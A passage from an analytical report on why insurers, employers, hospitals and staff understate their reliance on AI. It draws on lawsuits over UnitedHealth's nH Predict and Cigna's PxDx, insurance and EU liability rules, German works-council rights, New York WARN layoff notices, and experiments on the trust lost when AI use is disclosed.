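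The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 denials. Patients probably appeal when they have a strong case. Even a true error rate of 90% would not show whether a doctor or the program made the errors.

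A reported staff target is more relevant to who decided. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts that the news site STAT found internal documents in which managers aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers enforced the target for each patient, staff had almost no authority to depart from the projection, so their review was nominal. If the target applied to an average, staff could still have given one patient ten extra days and another ten fewer.

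Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed because UnitedHealth stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A company that understates its use of AI in a contract may therefore face a claim it could have avoided by not describing how it makes decisions. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) also argues that the unlawful use of nH Predict led members to overpay for their insurance.

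UnitedHealth tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status and expects the case to be ready for trial about a year later. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

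### Cigna and PxDx

The dispute over Cigna's PxDx system is about how little a reviewer can do and still count as the person who decided. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks a patient's diagnosis against a list of those that justify a given test or treatment. Doctors at Cigna then sign off on the denials. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica obtained. Former Cigna officials said that doctors did not open the patients' files.

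The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) calls PxDx an algorithm that lets doctors deny claims automatically in batches of hundreds or thousands. Cigna (2025) denies that it is an "algorithm", and the company has publicly described it as a simple way to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them. Cigna may be right that PxDx isn't AI in the modern sense, since a fixed list of matching codes doesn't need machine learning. But the label has little bearing on whether its doctors reviewed the claims, and 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to read a medical record.

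In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. He accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, after Cigna submitted a statement from one of its medical officials (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Patients usually can't tell which system handled their claim, so they depend on the insurer's account. On 30 October 2026 the remaining plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and neither court has ruled on whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

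### Records as evidence

In US federal courts, each side can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows how much an AI system's paper trail can include. UnitedHealth must produce:

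- documents analysing nH Predict, its design goals and whether the company meant it to supplant doctors' decisions
- its AI Review Board's records about the program, and the names of the board's members
- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who made care recommendations
- projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth, the company that developed nH Predict

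The court wanted to know how people at UnitedHealth used the program, and did not require its source code or data. A responsibly managed company records much of this use. For example, an AI oversight board may keep detailed minutes, which plaintiffs can then use as evidence.

Plaintiffs could also ask for the results of any trial that measured an insurer's reliance on AI, which gives the insurer another reason not to run one unless it expects a low figure. If the insurer's lawyers commission the trial, their advice may be privileged, but the underlying facts are not.

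Courts punish destroying records far more severely than failing to create them. When a party deliberately deletes electronic files to keep them from an opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the contents were unfavourable. No similar presumption normally applies to an override log that nobody set up, unless a law required one. Gaps in the record can therefore help the defendant. Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the age case. That may be true, because many employers never switched the features on. But an applicant whom the software did score could not prove it if nobody kept the score.

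### What mock jurors punish

Experiments with mock jurors can test whether hiding the use of AI would help a defendant at trial. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants judged physicians more favourably for following the AI when it recommended the standard dose, but not for rejecting it when it recommended an unusual one. Physicians who follow an AI's advice to give standard care would therefore have little reason to hide that they did so.

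Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 US adults a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They varied what the AI had found, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient:

| What participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
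|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the problem, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI was clearly worse for the radiologist than using no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI was not clearly better than using no AI, since the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A defendant would therefore gain most by concealing a disagreement with the AI. If the AI had also missed the problem, the defendant might want to publicise that, along with the AI's low error rate.

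A radiologist must decide whether to use AI before knowing whether it will agree with her. Taking the brain-bleed figures at face value, agreement lowers her chance of losing a lawsuit by about 6 percentage points, and disagreement raises it by about 17. Using AI would then increase her risk if it caught more than about a quarter of the bleeds she missed. Once she uses it, she can avoid the worst result by deferring to every warning, which increases her reliance on the AI whatever she later says about it.

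These participants read short summaries and answered alone, without the expert testimony and group deliberation of a real jury trial. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments also concerned individual physicians, so they provide little evidence of how a jury would treat an insurer or employer that used AI on thousands of people.

### Insurance exclusions and applications

Business insurance policies traditionally did not mention AI, so they might cover a loss involving AI if they covered the same loss from another cause. Some insurers are now moving to exclude such losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover things like injuries and defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for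 policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. This would exclude claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, by anyone.

An organization with such an exclusion has a reason to tell its insurer that a person made the decision. Suppose an adviser recommends a bad investment after reading an AI-written analysis. The policy might pay if the adviser's judgment caused the loss, but might not if the claim arises from the AI. The words "actual or alleged" limit how much the firm's own description can help, because the client's lawyers choose what to allege.

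Verisk's AI exclusions would make little difference to an employer sued over a CV-ranking tool, because general liability policies usually exclude employment disputes already. That employer would rely on employment practices insurance. Many insurers have not adopted AI exclusions, and some sell policies specifically for AI failures. An organization has to describe its AI accurately to get one of these policies.

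If an insurance application asks whether AI makes or influences employment decisions, an employer might answer "no" to get a lower premium. In most US states, an insurer can cancel a policy from the start if the applicant misstated something important to the insurer's decision to offer cover, though some states also require intent to deceive. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation within weeks.

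In English law, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to disclose to its insurer every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, including what a reasonable search would have revealed. A firm that avoided finding out how much its staff relied on AI would therefore have a poor excuse for not disclosing it. If the failure to disclose was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known.

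Understating AI use on an insurance application is therefore a risky way to save money. A false answer might save an employer $30,000 a year but lead the insurer to void the policy when the employer faces a $2 million claim. The employer then comes out ahead on average only if the yearly chance of both facing such a claim and being caught is below 1.5%. Insurers also tend to investigate most closely when they are about to pay a large sum.

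### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it harder for software makers to avoid liability by blaming a human user. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and treats software, including AI, as a product.

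Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property or personal data files. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own. A patient harmed by diagnostic software can therefore claim, but someone rejected by a CV-ranking tool can't.

Suppose an AI system misses a brain bleed, a radiologist signs the report, and the patient suffers lasting damage. The patient sues the software's manufacturer. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

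The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A breach of mandatory safety rules also creates a presumption of defect. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires, so having no records is less of an advantage.

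The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer might recover part of the money from the hospital. A human signatory therefore gives the manufacturer much less protection. The manufacturer still has a reason to describe its product modestly, because a court judges whether a product is defective partly by its intended and foreseeable use. The manufacturer can argue that software meant to assist an expert doesn't have to catch everything.

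The hospital normally isn't the manufacturer, so its own liability depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have given people similar help in claims based on fault, including claims against organizations that use AI, but withdrew it in 2025. An employer, bank or hospital in the EU that understates how far it relied on AI will therefore face its own country's rules on evidence.

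## Conflict with workers and unions

Admitting how much it relies on AI can also cause an employer trouble with its own staff. The employer might want to understate AI's role in decisions about workers, such as whom to hire, schedule, discipline or dismiss, or how far AI has taken over work, including decisions, that employees used to handle. Either can happen without the other. A warehouse might let software choose which packers to dismiss while people still do the packing, and an insurer might automate its claims but have managers choose which clerks to lay off.

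### What each admission costs

A worker who learns that software picked her for dismissal can ask whether anyone considered her case. Where employers must justify dismissals, as in much of Europe, she can raise this in court, and a nominal human review would be a weak defence. Her union may demand a say over the criteria, and her colleagues may lose respect for their managers. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people judged hiring and performance reviews less fair when an algorithm made the decision than when a manager did, but saw little difference for scheduling. Employers therefore have more reason to play down AI's role in performance reviews than in scheduling.

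Admitting that AI has replaced workers can lead to a strike or a dispute over severance. In the United States, an employer with a union generally has to bargain at least over the effects of layoffs. Staff who learn of a plan to automate their work may also leave while the employer still needs them. Suppose an insurer plans to automate claims over a year and needs its 100 clerks until then. If 30 of them leave early because of the news, and covering for each costs $20,000, announcing the plan costs the insurer $600,000. The insurer would be underreporting its use of AI if it still called the software an assistant once the software was settling most claims. Keeping quiet about the plan before then may be unfair to the clerks, but it isn't underreporting, because AI does not yet do the work.

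For some employers, acknowledging how far AI drives their decisions could mean admitting that they broke the law. New York's LOADinG Act bars most public employers in the state from transferring employees' duties to an automated system, even if nobody loses a job or pay, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. The institute, a think tank, opposes the law for slowing the adoption of useful software. The law also gives agencies a reason to say that software merely helps staff with a task that staff no longer really perform.

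### What a German works council can block

In Germany, the description of a tool can affect workers' rights. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which is legally separate from any union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology "designed" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, at the employer's expense. A labor court can stop the employer from using the technology in the meantime.

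The Federal Labor Court interprets "designed" to mean capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In a 2018 case about an Excel spreadsheet that recorded attendance, it refused to make an exception for trivial tools. An employer therefore gains nothing here by saying that managers make the final decision. It would have to show that the tool can't produce information about identifiable employees.

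In January 2024, Hamburg's labor court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. It ruled this way because the employer could not see what employees typed or when. The employer had not misdescribed the arrangement, but the council would have had a much stronger case if the company had bought accounts whose logs it could read.

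The council's right under section 95 depends much more on how far the employer relies on a tool. The employer needs the council's consent to guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss, and in workplaces with more than 500 employees the council can demand such guidelines. Since 2021 the act has stated that this also applies when an employer uses AI to draw them up. A rule that nobody with a score below 60 gets an interview is a selection guideline. If recruiters treat the score as a suggestion and judge each applicant separately, the employer can argue that it has no guideline, but if they never interview anyone below 60, the council can argue that the score is a guideline in practice.

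Other rights depend on different descriptions:

| What the employer might say | Right it could avoid | What the council could check |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool holds no data on individuals" | Consent to monitoring technology | Settings and logs |
| "The score is only a suggestion" | Consent to selection guidelines | Cut-offs and override rates |
| "This is ordinary statistics, not AI" | Help from an outside expert without having to prove the need for one | The supplier's technical documents |
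| "This is an update to existing software" | Negotiations over a major change to the business, and a compensation plan for staff | Staffing plans and job descriptions |

The last description would hardly help an employer making large cuts, because cutting enough staff triggers negotiations whatever the reason.

Understating AI's role in a dismissal could be especially damaging to the employer. An employer must tell the works council its reasons before dismissing anyone, and the dismissal is void if the employer deliberately misleads the council. Suppose a company dismisses a salesman because of an AI performance score but tells the council that his supervisor had noticed poor work. If he can prove that the company deliberately misled the council, he keeps his job.

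The monitoring rule can also make reliance harder to measure. A log of how often each recruiter overrides a CV-ranking tool records the recruiters' performance, so the employer needs the council's agreement to keep it. A council might reasonably accept only totals for a whole team. An employer that preferred not to know its override rate could cite the council's rights to explain why it has no log, though this would be a weak excuse if the employer had never asked for the council's agreement.

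### The nurses at Montefiore

A dispute at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, was partly about whether a piece of software was AI. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, another New York hospital system, ended a strike in February 2026 by ratifying three-year contracts (Fortune, 2026). Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, announced that the nurses had won their first contract safeguards against AI.

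Twelve of the Montefiore nurses worked in utilization review, where they read patients' files and argued to insurers that care was necessary. When they returned from the strike, they had to use a tool from Datavant to send information to insurers. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, said they had expected it only to help clear the backlog from the strike, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026). In May the hospital told all twelve that it was eliminating their jobs.

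The union said that AI had replaced twelve nurses at Montefiore, a New York hospital. Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* reported that a union officer called this a violation of the new contract. Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the tool as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). Ajita Mathew, one of the nurses, said management had told them that the program, Datavant, was not actually AI. Datavant's website calls it an AI platform. When Truthdig asked whether the program used AI, Montefiore's spokesperson did not address the question.

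These statements don't prove that Montefiore understated its reliance on AI, though they look damaging together. A company that sells AI can also sell software that merely copies records. Mathew said the nurses had been told that someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart, but not whether that meant a nurse or a machine. Shuler later wrote in the Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients* that two doctors and AI software had taken over the work. The hospital's description, "paperwork", may be fair if the doctors now decide which insurers' refusals to contest, but it leaves out the most important part of the job if the software in effect decides and the doctors approve its choices.

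If the contract restricts "artificial intelligence", the hospital could avoid the restriction by showing that the program is something else. A union could prevent this by protecting tasks instead, for instance by requiring negotiations before any software takes over the review of patients' files. More hospitals may soon face the same question of what counts as AI, as nurses at Allegheny General Hospital also secured limits on AI in a new contract, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

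### The New York layoff notice

The twelve layoffs at Montefiore were too few to require a notice under New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which applies only when at least 25 people lose their jobs. The act covers private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, and they must usually file the notice 90 days in advance.

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that employers would have to disclose in their New York WARN notices whether layoffs were related to their use of AI, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. In March the state's labor department introduced a form with a broader question, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* (2025) reports that an employer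 that ticks the box then specifies AI or another technology on another screen.

National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May that more than 160 companies had filed notices in the first year and none had ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). On 3 December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still reported no New York notice that cited AI. However, it described "the year since" the change, so it may rely on the first-year figures rather than a new count.

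### Why nobody ticked the box

Employers could have concealed AI's role in layoffs with little risk. National Law Review points out that they may doubt whether they have to answer the question about AI, because the legislature never amended the WARN Act to include it. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), by lawyers at another firm, describes the disclosure as a requirement. If the penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero, avoiding even mild embarrassment is reason enough to understate AI's role. But employers also gain little by hiding it, because ticking the box doesn't oblige them to pay severance or a tax.

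Amazon's layoffs show how hard it is to prove that a company has understated AI's role. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink its corporate workforce over the next few years. The following January, it laid off about 135 people at one Manhattan office, as part of 16,000 cuts that it attributed to "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", according to Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon’s job reduction plan*. That explanation is consistent with an empty box. Jassy's forecast does not show why these people lost their jobs, and Karan Girotra, a management professor at Cornell, thought the company was still scaling back after its pandemic hiring. Internal documents that named AI as a reason for the January cuts would be real evidence of underreporting.

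AI may not have caused many of the layoffs. The companies gave reasons such as bankruptcy, relocation and the end of a contract, which can explain layoffs without AI. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports an OECD survey in which 11% of employers that had adopted AI had cut staff in the past year, and only a fraction of those called AI a major reason. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considered the wave only delayed.

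Even so, it is surprising that no employer ticked the box. If each of 160 companies had an independent 2% chance of reporting that technology contributed, there would be about a 4% chance that none did. At 1% each, that chance would be 20%. So if the answers were honest and complete, technology probably played a part in layoffs at fewer than about one in fifty companies. That seems low, given that the question covers robots and ordinary software as well as AI.

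Employers elsewhere have been more willing to cite AI. Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,694 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, and 142,393 in the same months of 2026. These counts rely on employers' explanations, and some employers may blame AI for cuts that had other causes. Monthly counts also vary widely, from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). A few large announcements could account for much of the total, so one state might see none of them in a year. But the counts make it harder to believe that AI never contributed to a large layoff in New York.

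Many layoffs have mixed causes. Pinterest said in January 2026 that it was cutting up to 15% of its staff as part of an "AI-forward strategy" and moving resources to AI-focused roles, according to The Independent's *Did artificial intelligence really drive layoffs at Amazon and other firms?*. AI is a reason for such cuts even if no software does the work of the people who were laid off. An employer in that position might have to tick New York's box because of the words "technological innovation", but "automation" would not cover its case.

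When job cuts have several causes, an employer has a better excuse for being unable to say how many jobs AI eliminated than for denying that AI played any part. The form covers only whether technology contributed. Suppose a bank cuts 200 jobs, 110 because it is closing branches, 60 because demand has fallen and 30 because software now checks loan documents. An honest bank would report that technology contributed, even though the software accounts for only 15% of the cuts.

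The bank might still leave the box blank because the question is badly framed. National Law Review notes that the state has not made clear what counts as automation, or whether technology must be the only cause. A cautious lawyer could read the form narrowly and leave the box blank without anyone intending to deceive. This ambiguity is probably an important part of the explanation, because it affects every employer that filed, whereas concealment requires many of them to make the same choice separately. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, expected little from the form without clearer guidance.

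The zero is therefore good evidence that the form doesn't measure AI's effect on jobs, but weak evidence about the size of that effect or employers' honesty. Even perfect answers would miss much of the effect, because the form covers only mass layoffs and an employer that stops replacing people who leave never has to file. To distinguish between the explanations, the state could request the documents managers used to approve the cuts for a sample of filings.

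### Bills that would ask for more

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to get better answers, with different tests of whether AI caused a job loss:

| Measure | Status | Test | What employers would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's current form | In use since March 2025 | Technology "contributed" | A tick, then the technology |
| New York Senate Bill 8928 | Introduced January 2026 | "In whole or in part" | Share of jobs affected and a description of the technology |
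| New York automation displacement protection act | Introduced 2026 | "In whole or in substantial part" | Tasks to be automated and the supplier |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed June 2026; unsigned in late August | "In whole or in part" | Yearly estimates of jobs and hours lost or gained |
| California Senate Bill 951 | Signed September 2026 | "In whole or in substantial part" | Number of layoffs, tasks to be automated and type of technology |

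The bank would clearly have to report its 30 jobs under New York State Senate's *artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026), Senate Bill 8928. The bill would also write the question into the WARN Act itself, which should end the doubt about whether employers have to answer. In California, the bank could argue that 15% is not a "substantial part". Employers just above that threshold would be tempted to understate AI's role. A notice that meets the test must begin with the words "This notice is for a technology displacement", according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026), which gives the start date as 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027.

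Stronger protection for workers would also give employers more reason to understate AI's role in layoffs. Under the Automation Displacement Protection Act, employees who lose their jobs to AI would get 90 days of continued employment or pay, or a place in a retraining program. For 200 clerks on $1,500 a week, 90 days' pay comes to about $3.9 million, though some of this might overlap with their existing notice period. The bill sets fines of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, but these would matter only if the state could prove what caused the layoffs. California may face the same problem, since an order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in May 2026 tells state agencies to consider mandatory severance in response to AI-driven job losses, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order N-6-26*.

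The AI Labor Information Act would give employers less reason to hide that they are replacing workers with AI. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reported that an early version taxed companies that did so, but that its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because she had no clear plan for the revenue. Dropping it also removed the most obvious reason to underreport. The state would publish only combined figures, by sector, region and size of business, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), so an employer could report replacing workers without being publicly named. The act would also count jobs that employers leave unfilled because of AI, which layoff notices don't cover.

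But publishing only combined figures would stop unions and journalists from comparing an employer's report with what it tells investors. The state would have to make that comparison itself. The penalty of up to $500 a day is for failing to report, so an employer that submitted an implausibly low estimate would avoid it. An inspector who doubted the figure could start with the business case for buying the software, since the manager who requested the money may well have promised to cut a stated number of jobs.

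## The loss of trust after disclosure, and staff who hide their use of AI

An employer that admits how far it relies on AI may lose people's trust, even if it faces no legal or union obstacles. The disclosure penalty is the trust, approval or business that a person or organization loses after saying it used AI. Employees can suffer this penalty too, so they have reason to hide their use of AI, including from the managers who compile official figures.

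### What disclosure costs

The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment. It fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Trust fell even among participants who often used AI themselves. Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output, but trust still fell. An organization that wants to keep people's trust might therefore say nothing about its AI rather than play down its role.

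In a follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Some participants saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the rest saw no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. This means a random person from the second group would trust him more than a random person from the first about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Their second experiment showed the same pattern, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

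They also asked people how they would feel about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT for hiring decisions. One of the 76 who had concerns objected that the manager was "not paying attention herself to all of the candidates". That objection is as much to nominal review as to AI. Some of the loss of trust may therefore be a reasonable response to learning that nobody read the applications, and an employer could reduce it by having someone read them.

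Colleagues can be harsh judges too. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive lower ratings for competence and motivation. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes each experiment:

- 497 people imagined doing a task with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those in the AI group expected others to find them lazier and more replaceable, and were less willing to tell colleagues which tool they had used.
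- 1,215 people rated employees who had help from AI, from a coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than either of the other groups, so the penalty was not simply for needing help.
- 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, with pay that depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users leaned towards candidates who used it daily.
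- 1,006 people judged candidates for manual or digital tasks. The penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as writing personalized emails.

An employee's reason to hide AI use therefore depends on the boss and the job. The participants also judged strangers from short descriptions, so a manager who has known someone for years might react less strongly.

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. They rated its supposed author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Coworkers may also be less willing to help a colleague who works with AI, according to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*.

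### Penalties for people and for firms

Most of these experiments concern individuals, and the complaints are mostly about personal effort. Customers don't expect the same kind of effort from a company, and may care more about its prices or how quickly it answers. There is less evidence on firms, and it is more mixed. In one of the 2025 experiments, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use. But *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), which reviews several disclosure studies, notes that one study of advertising found both positive and negative effects.

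A doctor in private practice is somewhere between a person and a firm. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment. That is closer to a loss of business than a trust rating is, but nobody in the experiment needed a doctor. A customer who trusts an insurer 18% less may still renew because it is the cheapest. (How citizens judge automated government is a separate question, since they usually can't take their business elsewhere.)

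The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, found that trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed. If that holds more widely, a firm that has to disclose its use of AI would keep more trust with a short, vague label, which would tell readers little about how far it relied on AI.

Firms and their staff may also want to hide their use of AI from different people. A company that encourages its designers to use AI might not want its clients to know, while a designer might worry more about her manager finding out. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) described situations in which people would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they had used AI.

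### Whether it is worse to be found out

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user discloses it. Silence can still be the safer choice, because the user may never be found out. Suppose disclosure would reduce a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure would reduce it by 30% (the second figure is invented). She would then lose less trust on average by staying silent, unless the client had more than a two-in-three chance of finding out. The chance is probably much lower for one paragraph that she tidied up with a chatbot. A firm with 40 recruiters who all know about its screening software runs a greater risk of exposure, since any of them could reveal it.

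Silence also protects trust only if the audience suspects nothing. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which people read research abstracts. Readers speculated about where the text had come from when there was no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy, although abstracts written entirely by AI were trusted least. As in the unravelling argument, an organization has more reason to disclose when people treat its silence as a bad sign. An author who had used AI only for editing would gain most, because readers might otherwise assume heavier use.

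### When staff rely on AI less because someone is watching

Some workers respond to the penalty by changing their behavior. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers to categorize images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

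Workers switched their answers to follow the AI in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see this and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to judge them on expected accuracy alone. Telling them that the evaluator had heard about their good track record made no difference. They mostly feared that following the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

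That fear was justified, at least when fellow freelancers judged them. Almog rehired some workers to evaluate others, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. On average, evaluators marked someone down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

These freelancers relied on AI less, so they weren't underreporting. But the result complicates one remedy for underreporting, which is to log every AI recommendation beside the final decision. Officials who know their manager counts overrides may override more often, and some of those extra overrides will be mistakes. The log would still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to how officials behave in similar offices that keep no log.

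### How hidden use drops out of official figures

For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work. One man used it to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't correct her when she took him for a genius. He thought this put him ahead, because colleagues would keep coming to him for help. A trainee solicitor kept quiet about using AI because older colleagues looked down on it. A university lecturer avoided words such as "delves" in his writing because they are known signs of AI.

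Some workers who didn't mention using AI weren't trying to hide it. A software engineer told Xia and colleagues that nobody at his workplace cared how he got the job done, and a professor said she didn't discuss AI for the same reason she didn't discuss Excel. Others removed signs of AI mainly because they thought its writing was mediocre. The interviews took place between December 2024 and January 2025, so attitudes in those workplaces may have changed since.

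Staff can also understate their use of AI without lying. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, lists several ways scholars might do this, which could apply equally well in an office. Someone might remember rewriting the final draft but forget that a chatbot suggested the main idea. She might compare herself with an imaginary colleague who accepts everything the AI produces, and conclude that her own use was minor. She might also write that she "consulted" AI tools, which could describe almost any level of use. Loi expects the pressure to understate to be strongest for the most important work. This is an argument rather than a finding, but if it is true, the least reliable reports would concern the decisions that matter most.

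Small omissions can add up as a figure moves through an organization. Suppose the hypothetical claims agency has 100 officials, and 60 of them privately ask a chatbot whether to approve difficult claims. In a staff survey, only 30 of them admit it. Their team leaders worry about questions over data protection and report only 20 of those 30. The director then tells a regulator that 20% of officials use chatbots for decisions, when the true figure is 60%. If she had good reason to believe the figure she was given, she has made an honest error.

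Hidden use can distort the agency's other measures too. When an official rejects the approved system's recommendation because a private chatbot gave a different answer, the log records a human override. If the agency ran a trial that withheld the approved system's recommendations from a control group, officials in that group could still ask their chatbots. The trial would then compare officials who had two AI systems with officials who had one, and the agency would probably underestimate how far AI drives its decisions. However, if the 60 officials used chatbots only to improve the wording of letters, the agency would have many more AI users than it reported, but its decisions would not depend on AI any more than it reported.

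### What people admit and what they say about others

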